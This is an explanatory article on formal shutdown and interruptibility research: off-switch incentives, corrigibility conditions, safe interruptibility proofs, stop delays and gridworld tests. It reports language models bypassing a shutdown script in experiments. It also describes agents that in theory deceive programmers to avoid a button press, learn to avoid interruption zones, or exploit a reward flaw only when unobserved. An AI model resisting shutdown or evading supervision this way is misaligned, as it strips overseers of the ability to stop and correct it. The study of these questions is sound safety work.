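# Timing assumptions in formal results on interrupting and switching off AI agents

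## The shutdown problem and the time it takes to stop an agent

The shutdown problem is how to build an artificial agent that switches off when its operators ask, does not interfere with their asking, and still does its job well. In this literature, an agent is anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a simulated robot on a grid or a language model with write access to a company's files. Since about 2015, much of the work has been mathematical. Researchers define a small model containing an agent, a person and some kind of button, and prove what the agent will do about the button.

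A formal model of shutdown has to specify the order of moves. The person's signal may come before the action it concerns or after it, or the agent may wait until the person has answered. The order hardly matters for a slow machine, but when software can finish a job while a person is still reading the log, it determines whether a theorem about shutdown is relevant to preventing damage.

### Why an agent might avoid the off switch

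An agent can have a reason to resist being switched off even if nobody programs a survival instinct into it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot whose only goal is to bring as much coffee as possible has a reason to keep its off switch out of reach, because it can't bring any while it is off. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal.

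The same reasoning applies when the agent has been given the wrong goal, which is when people most want the switch to work. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that an agent may know its programmers meant to give it a different goal. The agent still ranks outcomes by the goal it has, so it ranks being corrected as worse than keeping that goal.

Researchers dispute how far this applies to real systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many goals, including respect for human wishes, and that staying switched on can serve one goal while damaging another. He is also unconvinced by the experiments. In the one he examines most closely, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that the next request for a problem would run a shutdown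 script. Three models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) bypassed the script and kept answering in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt asked them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5, 2% for o3 and 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the prompt put allowing shutdown above every other instruction. A team at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply.

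Thorstad concludes that clear requests prevent most of the behaviour, which seems about right for these models, all of them from 2025. But Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, points out that most models in the same experiments resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that should outrank anything a user types. So the argument from goals identifies a reason for an agent to resist, but whether the agent acts on that reason depends on what else it values and on how people phrase and place their instructions.

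### What Soares and colleagues asked for

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it, despite the default incentive not to. They informally describe such an agent as one that tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and that does not manipulate or deceive the programmers. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it preserves the programmers' ability to shut it down even as it modifies itself or builds other agents.

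To make this exact they strip the situation down to three time steps. The agent takes one action. The programmers then press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally the agent takes one more action, which may be to shut down. The programmers have two utility functions, that is, two ways of scoring outcomes with numbers. One, U<sub>N</sub>, is their first attempt at writing down what they want, and it may be wrong. The other, U<sub>S</sub>, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into a single function U that meets five conditions:

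1. U gives the agent reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no reason to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no reason to press the button itself or to bring about a press by other means.
4. U gives it reason to build other agents only so far as those agents obey shutdown commands too.
5. In all other respects the agent maximises U<sub>N</sub>.

The natural first try is to score outcomes by U<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button and by U<sub>S</sub> if somebody does. Some invented numbers show what goes wrong. Let the agent's ordinary work be worth 10 when nobody presses, and let the chance of a press be 50% if the agent leaves the matter alone. At a cost of 1 to its work, the agent can push that chance down to 10%, by deceiving the programmers for instance, or up to 90%, by alarming them. Its expected score then depends on how many points the designers attach to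 shutting down:

| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the agent gets too few points for shutting down, it does best by obstructing the button, and if it gets too many, it does best by provoking a press, possibly by deliberately doing something harmful. It leaves the button alone only when shutting down is worth about as much as carrying on. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general form.

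They then examine a repair called utility indifference, which adjusts the score for shutdown after each possible first action so that the agent expects the same score whether or not the button is pressed. An agent built this way shuts down when it observes a press, and it will not give up any expected score to change the odds of one. But it also will not give up any to keep its own creations obedient to the button, so condition 4 fails. The agent also has an incentive to "manage the news" by making an unpressed button a sign of a good outcome. Suppose a coin toss will give it 10 on heads and nothing on tails, for an expected score of 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, then no press implies heads and its expected score rises to 10, so it builds the arm.

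Another theorem in the paper, more relevant to timing, shows that under utility indifference the agent chooses its first action exactly as a U<sub>N</sub>-maximiser would if it believed that nobody was going to press the button. U<sub>N</sub> is the function the programmers do not trust. If a flaw in U<sub>N</sub> affects that first action, the agent still completes the action, because the button, even when it works as designed, controls only what the agent does afterwards. The five conditions allow this because none of them limits how much an agent may do before a stop reaches it.

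Soares and colleagues (2015) did not claim to have a solution, and eight years later Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, still knew of no algorithm that gives a system reason to accept correction across a range of plausible toy examples. Soares and colleagues also warned that an agent halfway through constructing a building cannot simply freeze its heavy machinery, since that might endanger people nearby. If shutdown means taking down what it has built, parts of the agent may have to keep running for hours or days.

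### Terms from reinforcement learning

The agent in that model acts only twice. Much of the other work concerns agents that act repeatedly, some of which learn as they go. This work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward.

In each round of such a model, called a time step, the agent takes one action and receives one observation. The history is the record of all actions and observations so far. The agent acts according to a policy, a rule that assigns to every history an action, or a probability for each available action. Each observation comes with a number called the reward, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

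Later rewards usually count for less in that total. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ<sup>k</sup>, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 ten steps away counts for about 0.35 now. The discount factor also determines how much an agent loses by shutting down. A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total, which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. If being off earns nothing, the agent with the higher γ loses ten times as much by shutting down.

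Because histories get long, many results assume a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. The usual example is a simple board game, where what happens next depends on where the pieces are, regardless of how they got there.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down outdoors and carries it in, which earns it nothing. Going out therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting. The robot learns to stay inside and sort, which nobody intended, because the human interventions affect what it learns about the task. A robot that could disable its own off switch might learn to do so in the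 same way.

### Stop delay and intervention window

In all of these models, time steps give the order of events but have no length in seconds. Stopping a real agent takes time, so two further quantities are necessary.

The stop delay is the time from the start of a harmful action until a stop takes effect. It includes the time needed to notice the action, decide to stop it, send the signal and halt the agent. The intervention window is the time from the start of the same action until its harm can no longer be prevented or undone. A stop prevents the harm only if the stop delay is shorter than the intervention window.

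Suppose an agent with access to a file store begins to delete 1,000 files it should have left alone. Perez counts erasing a filesystem among the things agents can now do. There is no backup, and at 50 files a second the agent would delete them all in 20 seconds. A person watching needs 8 seconds to notice and 2 seconds to decide, and the signal takes 1 more second to take effect, so the stop delay is 11 seconds. By then the agent has deleted 11 × 50 = 550 files, and 55% of the harm is done.

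Strictly, each file has its own window. The agent deletes the first file after a fiftieth of a second, too soon for any human supervisor to save it, and the last after 20 seconds. The stop saves the 450 files whose windows are longer than 11 seconds. The share lost is the deletion rate times the stop delay, divided by the number of files, up to 100%. At 100 files a second the agent would finish in 10 seconds, and the same person, reacting just as quickly, would save no files.

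Better hardware for the button would change little. A signal that took effect instantly would save only 50 more files, because the person takes 10 of the 11 seconds. Perez describes the same problem with a far simpler machine, an escalator in a station near Boston. In February 2026 a man fell and was caught at the foot of the escalator, and riders walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. The stop button was marked, needed no expertise and worked immediately, so the delay came entirely from people not pressing it.

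By contrast, designers can often set the length of the window. If the file store kept deleted files for thirty days, the window for every file would be thirty days, and an 11-second delay would mean an afternoon of restoring files. Presumably for this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes reversal in its principle of interruptibility. Under that principle, operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse what an agent does, and whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs has a duty to revert its effects where necessary. Railways dealt with the same inequality differently, by limiting speed. Perez notes that the physics of braking fixes how long a train needs to stop and no rule can shorten it, but a speed limit can make the available stop good enough.

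In this example, the effect of the stop also depends on what the modeller counts as one time step. If a step is the deletion of one file, the stop arrives after step 550 and can prevent the remaining 450 deletions. If a step is the single command "delete this folder", all 1,000 files are deleted in step one, before the earliest stop the model allows. Both descriptions fit the same twenty seconds, so a theorem about stopping the agent can hold under both but be useful in practice only under the first.

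### Three promises

A claim that an agent is safely interruptible, or has no reason to resist shutdown, may be about learning, incentives or harm. A claim about learning is that the agent does not learn from past interruptions to avoid future ones, the way the warehouse robot did in the rain. A claim about incentives is that the agent has nothing to gain by preventing the stop. A claim about harm is that stopping the agent limits the damage to the outside world.

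An agent can cooperate fully with shutdown and still do damage before the stop signal arrives. Suppose the file-deleting agent has never learned to avoid the button, has no motive to interfere with it, and halts as soon as it receives the signal. It still deletes 550 files in the 11 seconds before that. Its compliance limits the damage, since an agent that resisted would have deleted all 1,000 files, but does not shorten the delay.

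Orseau and Armstrong prove that some learning algorithms come in the long run to act as if they will not be interrupted again, even when a mechanism repeatedly and temporarily overrides the agent's choice of action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is unsure what a person wants, and assumes that person is rational, does better by proposing its action and waiting than by bypassing the off switch. Carey and Everitt come closest to a guarantee against harm. They show that an agent meeting their conditions for "shutdown instructability" leaves the human, on average, no worse off than a chosen neutral level.

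## When an interruption takes effect in safe interruptibility

The warehouse robot learned to stay indoors because it experienced the shutdowns in the rain as part of its task. To keep shutdowns from affecting what an agent learns, Orseau and Armstrong override its behaviour and leave its observations unchanged. During an interruption, the designers' policy picks the actions, but they appear in the agent's records as its own choices.

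Every time step follows the same order. At step t:

1. The agent starts with the history h of everything before step t.
2. The initiation function I converts h into a number between 0 and 1. The number is 1 if the history calls for an interruption, for example because the last observation included a signal from an operator's remote control.
3. The model multiplies I(h) by θ<sub>t</sub>, a cap between 0 and 1, and makes a random draw with the resulting probability.
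4. If the draw succeeds, the agent's action comes from the interruption policy π<sup>INT</sup>, which might simply stop all motion. Otherwise it comes from the agent's own policy π.
5. The agent performs the action and receives an observation, which includes a reward. Both join the history, and step t + 1 begins.

The probability that the agent takes action a at step t is therefore

INT<sup>θ</sup>(π)(a | h) = θ<sub>t</sub> I(h) π<sup>INT</sup>(a | h) + (1 − θ<sub>t</sub> I(h)) π(a | h)

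Orseau and Armstrong's interruption operator, INT<sup>θ</sup>, turns any policy π into an interruptible one. Suppose the stop signal is on, so that I(h) = 1, and θ<sub>t</sub> is 0.9. If a robot's own policy is always to drive forward and its interruption policy is always to stand still, it will stand still with probability 0.9 and drive forward with probability 0.1. Keeping θ<sub>t</sub> below 1 leaves the agent some chance to explore places where people keep stopping it, and θ<sub>t</sub> rises towards 1 as learning goes on.

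In their Remark 2, Orseau and Armstrong explain that θ and I are part of the agent and describe how it responds once someone has pressed the button or a digitally signed message has arrived. They are not the probability that a person presses the button. Whether and when anybody presses it is part of the environment, so the model has no variable for how long a person takes to notice a problem or how long the signal takes to travel. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) extends the theory to several agents that learn at once and makes the order of events explicit. At each step, the agent first observes the button as PUSHED or RELEASED, then chooses an action.

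### What safe interruptibility requires

An agent's policy π is safely interruptible if, for any initiation function and any interruption policy, there is a sequence of caps θ<sub>t</sub> rising to 1 for which, with probability 1,

V\*<sub>t</sub> − V<sup>π</sup><sub>t</sub> → 0 as t grows

V\*<sub>t</sub> and V<sup>π</sup><sub>t</sub> both start from the agent's actual history, including interruptions, and assume that no further interruptions will come. V\*<sub>t</sub> is the expected discounted reward from then on under the best possible policy, and V<sup>π</sup><sub>t</sub> is the same quantity under the agent's own policy. A weaker version of the definition requires only that the gap between them, averaged over all steps so far, go to zero. Under either version, an agent that people have stopped many times should end up acting as if nobody will stop it again.

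The definition compares two amounts of future reward. Damage that the agent did before or during an interruption does not enter into it.

Theorem 8 of the paper describes an agent that fails in an environment with two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.5. In state s<sub>1</sub>, action a earns a reward of 1 and takes the agent to s<sub>2</sub>, while action b earns 0.9 and keeps it in s<sub>1</sub>. In s<sub>2</sub>, action a also earns 1, but an interruption there forces action b, which earns nothing.

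Without interruptions, an agent that always chooses a earns 1 at every step, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. If interruptions occur in s<sub>2</sub> at least half the time, the agent earns 1 now, has at best an even chance of earning 1 at the next step (0.25 after discounting), and can earn at most 1 at every step after that (0.5 in total after discounting). These sum to 1.75, but the true value is lower because later interruptions also reduce its reward. An agent that always chooses b stays in s<sub>1</sub>, where no interruptions occur, and earns 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8.

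| Policy | Value without interruptions | Value with interruptions in s<sub>2</sub> at least half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always a | 2 | less than 1.75 |
| Always b | 1.8 | 1.8 |

An agent that treats interruptions as part of its task therefore settles on b. Like the robot that stays in and sorts boxes, it avoids the place where the button works but never touches the button. In a future without interruptions, it would always fall 0.2 short of the best policy, so it is not safely interruptible.

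### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Whether a learning algorithm ends up choosing b depends on one term in its update rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are standard algorithms that keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After every step they move the relevant estimate some way towards a target, which is the reward r just earned plus the discounted value of the next state s′:

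- Q-learning's target is r + γ max<sub>a′</sub> Q(s′, a′), which uses the best entry for the next state.
- Sarsa's target is r + γ Q(s′, a<sub>next</sub>), which uses the action the agent actually takes next.

In the two-state example, suppose both algorithms start with estimates that are correct without interruptions. In s<sub>2</sub>, action a is worth 2 and action b is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The agent takes a in s<sub>1</sub>, earns 1 and arrives in s<sub>2</sub>. Q-learning's target uses the highest estimate in s<sub>2</sub>, so it is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 whether or not an interruption follows. Sarsa's target is computed after the next action is chosen and uses the estimate for that action. If an interruption forces b half the time, Sarsa's target is 2 half the time and 1.5 the other half, or 1.75 on average. Staying in s<sub>1</sub> with action b has an estimate of 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 at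 this point, so Sarsa's estimates come to favor b in s<sub>1</sub>.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the agent explores enough and can always return to earlier states, and that Sarsa is not. Their fix, Safe-Sarsa, changes only the update target. It computes the target using an action drawn from the policy the agent would have followed without the interruption, instead of the action the agent took next.

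*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the Q-learning result to any mechanism that replaces the action an agent chose with a different one, including hardware faults and physical damage. It also shows that whether an agent learns about interruptions depends on its learning target. The agent learns about them if the target includes actions that an interruption forced on it. Researchers had attributed the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to Q-learning being off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another, whereas Sarsa is on-policy and learns about the policy it follows. But Langlois and Everitt's Virtual Sarsa, which uses the same kind of target as Safe-Sarsa, is on-policy and still converges to the same values as Q-learning.

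### What the model assumes about time

An interruption can prevent an action only if the signal is in the history before the agent chooses that action. A signal that arrives just after the choice takes effect at the next step. This timing is reasonable if the world stays still while the agent thinks, as a chessboard does. Ramstedt and Pal (2019) point out in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* that standard models assume the world stays still, and that researchers often make this true by pausing the simulation or by keeping the time for choosing an action negligible.

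In Ramstedt and Pal's alternative, the agent has one time step to choose each action, during which the environment changes under the action it chose before. They show that this amounts to a constant one-step delay, which the standard model can represent by including the pending action in the state. Such an agent therefore always has one action under way when an interruption signal arrives. Unless the interruption can cancel that action, it would take effect one step late even if the supervisor had no reaction time.

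Much of the testing of language models has relied on the same simplification, which Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) call the frozen world assumption. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, they dropped it and changed the task while models were still reasoning about it. Performance fell by up to 60% when the new information came late. The experiment measured accuracy, not safety, and the models are a year old, but it suggests that results that assume a frozen world may not hold when the world changes during reasoning.

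The model also treats an action as indivisible. Nothing can happen between the agent's choice and the next observation, so an action happens either completely or not at all. In deployed systems, an action can be half finished when an interruption arrives. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes what an aborted request leaves behind on the servers that run language-model agents: output waiting in a buffer, and unfinished work that can still affect the application. The paper's system, RETIRE, first withdraws the old run's permission to publish anything and then limits how much longer that run can continue. In replays of recorded interruptions of coding agents, no obsolete output got through. However, withdrawing permission can only hold back effects that have not yet left the system, so it cannot stop a command that has already reached a file store.

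In the formal model, the agent does one thing per step, so one check per step is enough. A language-model agent may start several tools in what its software counts as a single step. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a set of design rules for the software that connects a language model to its tools, compares two places to check for a stop. Checking once per step adds little overhead, but a tool can still start after a stop has been requested. Checking before every tool start and every new request to the language model prevents this but requires more checks. The document also lists a fault that occurs when someone kills a short run just before the program is ready to receive signals. The run ends, but the command it started keeps running.

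### How the length of a step hides speed

Because a step has no length in seconds, the model does not include an agent's speed, and the theorem applies in the same way to fast and slow agents. If a stop signal reaches an agent 2 seconds after the event that prompted it, an agent that acts once every 2 seconds gets the signal one step late, while an agent that acts 50 times a second gets it 100 steps late.

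There is also no neutral choice of step length. Ramstedt and Pal recommend matching the step to the time the agent needs to compute an action, so that it can start on the next action immediately. This is sensible for control, but it makes the step length depend on the agent's hardware. If a new chip doubles the agent's speed, the person's delay is still 2 seconds but now lasts 200 steps instead of 100.

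Long steps also hide how quickly an interruption takes effect. Orseau and Armstrong note that their interruptions resemble the options framework, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) introduced in *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* so that one choice could last many steps. An option is a policy the agent follows for a while, such as picking up an object or going to lunch. *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* explains that the simplest planning methods treat options only as "opaque indivisible units", then looks inside them and lets the agent abandon one partway. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2021) extends this kind of interruption to agents that maximise average rather than discounted reward.

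In that work, the agent breaks off an option when a better one becomes available. A person who wants to stop the agent partway through an option also needs it to be able to break off. If an option lasts 60 seconds and a stop signal arrives after one second, an agent that checks for signals only when it chooses an option will stop 59 seconds later. If the only change is that the agent checks at every elementary step of 0.02 seconds, it will stop within 0.02 seconds of the signal.

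### A signal that arrives late

The learning guarantee holds under any delay in the signal. Orseau and Armstrong do not argue this in their paper, but the argument requires only their definition.

Let I be an initiation function that responds immediately, so that I(h) = 1 as soon as the history h warrants a stop. To delay it by k steps, define I<sub>k</sub> as 0 during the first k steps and, after that, as I applied to the history without its last k steps. I<sub>k</sub> also takes a history and returns a number between 0 and 1, so it is an initiation function too. The definition of safe interruptibility covers every initiation function, so an agent that meets it also meets it when the signal is k steps late, however large k is. A real person's delay varies, but this changes little, because the initiation function can respond to the signal in whichever observation it arrives.

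To keep their Q-learning proofs simple, Orseau and Armstrong let I depend only on the current state, but a delayed signal depends on earlier states. They say in a footnote that most of their results do not need this restriction, because letting I depend on the past affects the agent's policy but not the environment. That seems right for delays. Their proof that the agent still explores enough uses only the fact that I never exceeds 1. And Q-learning's target depends on the reward and the next state, which follow from the agent's action regardless of why the agent took it.

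The paper gives the example of interrupting a robot on the verge of a cliff. Suppose the robot moves one cell per step, its third step would take it off the edge, and the danger is apparent before step 1. With no delay, the interruption policy takes control at step 1 and the robot backs away. With a two-step delay, it takes control at step 3, when the robot is on the last safe cell. With a four-step delay, it takes control at step 5, but the robot fell at step 3.

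The theorem still holds in that last case. As long as someone carries the robot back up after each fall and it keeps exploring, its policy converges to the one that would be best without interruptions, but the stop never prevents a fall. For the stop to be useful, its delay k must be smaller than the number of steps to the edge. These are the stop delay and the intervention window, counted in steps, and the definition of safe interruptibility includes neither.

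An agent can meet the definition even if the button never works. If I is 0 for every history, pressing the button has no effect, but I is still an initiation function. A Q-learning agent meets the definition in this case because it is never interrupted, so it learns just as it would without interruptions. Because the guarantee about learning holds "for any initiation function", it is very general, but it cannot depend on whether the button works in time.

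A late signal may also cause harm. An interruption policy of "stop all motion" works well at a cliff edge, but if the signal arrives 100 steps later, it may stop the robot in the middle of a road. The definition also covers every interruption policy, so this doesn't affect the learning guarantee either.

The robot's reward would eventually keep it away from the edge. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have written a correct reward function, and a robot that loses reward by falling will learn from the falls. If the designers forgot to penalise falling, the robot has nothing else to learn from, because a safely interruptible algorithm does not learn from people's repeated attempts to stop it there.

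### What the theorem was for

One defence of the theorem is that it is about learning, and that nobody claimed it would limit damage. El Mhamdi and colleagues complain that newspapers described the 2016 paper as Google's "big red button" for stopping dangerous AI. They argue that the technical challenge is to train an agent that does not learn to avoid a kill switch, rather than to build the switch. MIRI, the Berkeley research institute where Armstrong was an associate, also made a limited claim when it announced the paper, presenting interruptibility as an attempt to formalise one part of corrigibility.

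The guarantee is also useful when stops are slow. In an invented example, a robot makes one delivery per episode, through an area where people do not want it. The careful route takes 10 steps and earns 1. A rough route takes 3 steps and earns 0.9, because the robot damages part of the load. A stop takes 4 steps to take effect and cancels the delivery. With Sarsa, the robot learns to take the rough route, because the careful route nearly always ends in a stop and the rough one never does. With Q-learning and a discount factor of 0.99, it still prefers the careful route, so people can still stop it halfway. An agent that learns from interruptions can learn to finish before they take effect, which shortens the intervention window, and safe interruptibility removes that incentive.

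El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob's car behind. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is too near. Bob's car therefore learns to follow closely. When Adam needs to brake in the snow, he can't, because Bob's car is too close, even though his brakes still work. Giving each car its own safely interruptible algorithm would not be enough, because each car also learns from what happens to the other.

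Langlois and Everitt describe an experiment in which a supervisor simulates the agent's policy before letting it act for real, and aborts the task if the simulated agent exploits a flaw in the reward. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw every time, and the supervisor always caught it. An evolution strategy, which searches directly for the policy that earns the most reward, learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Q-learning earned less reward, but its behavior revealed the flaw, so Langlois and Everitt consider it arguably the preferable agent.

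The defence is correct about what Orseau and Armstrong proved, but it fits less well with their stated reasons for proving it. Their abstract begins with an agent that operates in real time under human supervision, and an operator who presses the button to "prevent the agent from continuing a harmful sequence of actions". In their conclusion, they recommend safe interruptibility for taking control of a misbehaving robot whose actions may have irreversible consequences. For that purpose, the press has to come before the irreversible step, and the model cannot represent whether it does. The word "continuing" helps a little, since it implies only cutting a sequence short, but an agent taking 50 actions a second can complete a sequence of 100 by the time a signal with a 2-second delay arrives. The claim that a kill switch is no technical challenge was reasonable for robots that move at about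 the pace of the people watching them, but it is much less convincing for software.

### The off-switch test in AI Safety Gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a DeepMind paper, introduced a set of small environments on grids of at most 10 by 10 cells, including one that turned the theory of safe interruptibility into a test. The agent has to cross a warehouse to a goal worth 50 points, and it loses 1 point per step. The direct route goes through a narrow corridor containing an interruption tile. When the agent enters that tile, the environment has a 50% chance of freezing it there until the episode ends, which happens after at most 100 steps. The agent can take a longer path to step on a button that disables the interruption. An agent that only maximizes points should press the button, while a safely interruptible one should ignore it and go straight through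 the corridor.

Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms that use neural networks in place of a table, for a million steps each. A2C, which is on-policy, learned to press the button. Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, did not, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts, but only after a small change to its code. The change made the program record the move the agent actually made, rather than the one it had proposed, when an interruption overrode Rainbow's move. Otherwise Rainbow would have learned that walking left from that tile leads nowhere, as if the interruption were part of the warehouse.

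Langlois and Everitt repeated the test with 100 million training steps. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, though individual runs of Virtual Sarsa fluctuated. Ordinary Sarsa and an evolution strategy disabled it. In a companion test, the agent can drink a bottle of whisky on its way, after which most of its moves are random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while ordinary Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided it. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions also ignores harmful changes, unless the designers make those changes part of the environment.

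The agents were small, and the test only approximated the definition. Leike and colleagues warn that the test can break down if an agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted. Interruption in the test is also instantaneous. The environment determines whether to interrupt the agent as it enters the tile, with no delay for a person to notice a problem or for a signal to arrive. The stated reason for interrupting the agent is that it might collide with warehouse workers in the corridor, but the grid contains no workers, so the test cannot measure collisions.

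If the freeze took hold some steps after the agent entered the tile, late enough for the agent to reach the goal first, going to the button would be a detour with no benefit. Even A2C would then have reason to leave the button alone, so both agents would pass the test because of the delay.

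## What safe interruptibility promises only in the long run

Armstrong (2016), in *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents*, describes interruptibility as a policy converging to optimality. Convergence concerns infinitely many steps, so the definition doesn't limit what the agent does on any particular day. It also makes the stop button less reliable, because θ, the highest probability with which the agent obeys a stop signal at a given step, usually has to start below 1 and may only approach 1 as learning goes on.

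### Why the button sometimes has to fail

A Q-learning agent learns what an action is worth by taking it. If people interrupt it every time it enters some state, and θ is 1, it always takes the interruption policy's action there.

In the two-state example, the best plan without interruptions is to choose action a everywhere, and interruptions in s<sub>2</sub> force action b. Suppose an interruption comes on every visit to s<sub>2</sub>, θ is 1, and the agent's estimates all start at zero. The agent never tries a in s<sub>2</sub>, so its estimate for that action stays at zero. A visit to s<sub>2</sub> earns nothing and leads at best back to s<sub>1</sub>, so the agent comes to value s<sub>2</sub> at no more than 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9. Action a in s<sub>1</sub> is then worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45, against 1.8 for staying in s<sub>1</sub>, so even Q-learning learns to avoid the state where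 people interrupt it.

To prevent this, Orseau and Armstrong let some of the agent's own actions through. They give two schedules for θ, each paired with a schedule for ε, the probability that the agent picks an action at random when nobody interrupts it. The first depends on n, the number of visits to the current state, with ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n. The second depends only on the step number t, with ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t. The constants c and c′ can be anything above 0 and up to 1. With both set to 1 and natural logarithms, θ rises as follows:

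| θ | Step at which 1 − 1/log t reaches it | Visits after which 1 − 1/√n reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 22,000 | 100 |
| 0.95 | about 480 million | 400 |
| 0.99 | about 10<sup>43</sup> | 10,000 |

At 50 actions a second, θ reaches 0.9 on the logarithmic schedule in about 7 minutes and 0.95 in about 112 days. It would take more than 10<sup>34</sup> years to reach 0.99. The schedule based on visits is much faster, but it starts again in every state. On the first visit to a state θ is 0, so the button does nothing, though people may well want to stop an agent in a situation it has never met before. On the fourth visit the button works half the time.

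These schedules are sufficient for the proofs, but designers do not have to use a constant of 1. With c′ = 0.01, θ is 0.99 on the first visit to a state. However, a smaller c′ slows learning wherever people intervene. If they interrupt the agent on every visit to a state with m available actions, the chance that it randomly picks a given action on visit n is at least cc′/(mn). The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent picks that action infinitely often, as the proof requires. But with two actions and both constants at 1, the bound guarantees an average of only about 5 such picks in the first 10,000 visits, and lowering c′ to 0.01 reduces that to 0.05.

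Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ can grow faster without losing the convergence guarantees. Their argument for the schedule based on visits depends only on the product of ε and 1 − θ, so θ can rise faster, making the button more reliable, if ε falls more slowly. With ε = 1/n<sup>0.1</sup> and θ = 1 − 1/n<sup>0.9</sup>, θ reaches 0.99 after about 170 visits. However, after 10,000 visits the agent would still act at random 40% of the time when left alone, compared with 1% under the original schedule.

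El Mhamdi and colleagues call the convergence "really slow" and explain that the schedules allow for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step. They expect that practical systems could use faster schedules, which is reasonable where interruptions are occasional. If I never exceeds 0.5 in any state, at least half of the agent's random choices are carried out even with θ at 1, and the proof needs no cap on θ. But if the agent's state includes whether someone has pressed an emergency stop button, I is 1 in every state where the button is pressed.

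### Holding a stop over many steps

The model makes an independent draw at every step, so an operator who holds the button down for 100 steps needs 100 successful draws in a row. With θ at 0.9, the probability that the agent stays interrupted throughout is 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.00003. With θ at 0.99, it is about 0.37. Raising it to 99% requires a θ of about 0.9999, which takes roughly 100 million visits to the state if θ = 1 − 1/√n.

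Each lapse lasts one step, so the damage depends on how much the agent can do in one step. The file-deleting agent had 450 files left when the stop arrived. If it normally deletes one file per step at 50 steps a second, and θ is 0.9, it still deletes about 5 files a second after the stop and finishes in about 90 seconds. With θ at 0.99 it takes about 15 minutes, which gives someone time to cut the power. If a single step can delete the whole folder, the first lapse deletes everything, and with θ at 0.9 that lapse comes after a fifth of a second on average.

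Orseau and Armstrong mention, as future work, an agent that people interrupt for an hour every night at 2 a.m. If the agent takes one step per second and each step is interrupted with probability θ = 0.99, it would still follow its own policy for about 36 steps of that hour. Drawing once per press instead of once per step would make the stop last the full hour with probability θ. But if that draw failed, the button would do nothing until somebody pressed it again, and the proofs cover only separate draws for each step.

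By contrast, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for operators to be able to intervene "at any point" and for developers to build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop. In Orseau and Armstrong's model, θ is part of the agent, so a mechanism that bypasses the agent also bypasses θ. This is the better design for an emergency, but for an agent that is still learning, it amounts to setting θ to 1, which brings back the problem in the two-state example.

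### Worlds in which the agent can undo everything

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa also assume a finite world in which the agent can get from any state to any other in finite time. Without this assumption, the agent could not try every action in every state infinitely often. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) note in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that under this kind of assumption, "every mistake can be recovered from".

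In such a world, nothing an agent does before a late stop is permanent, so the intervention window never ends and no stop delay is too long. The assumption holds for the robot that falls off the cliff, because somebody carries it back up, but it fails for an agent that deletes files with no backup, because no sequence of actions can restore them.

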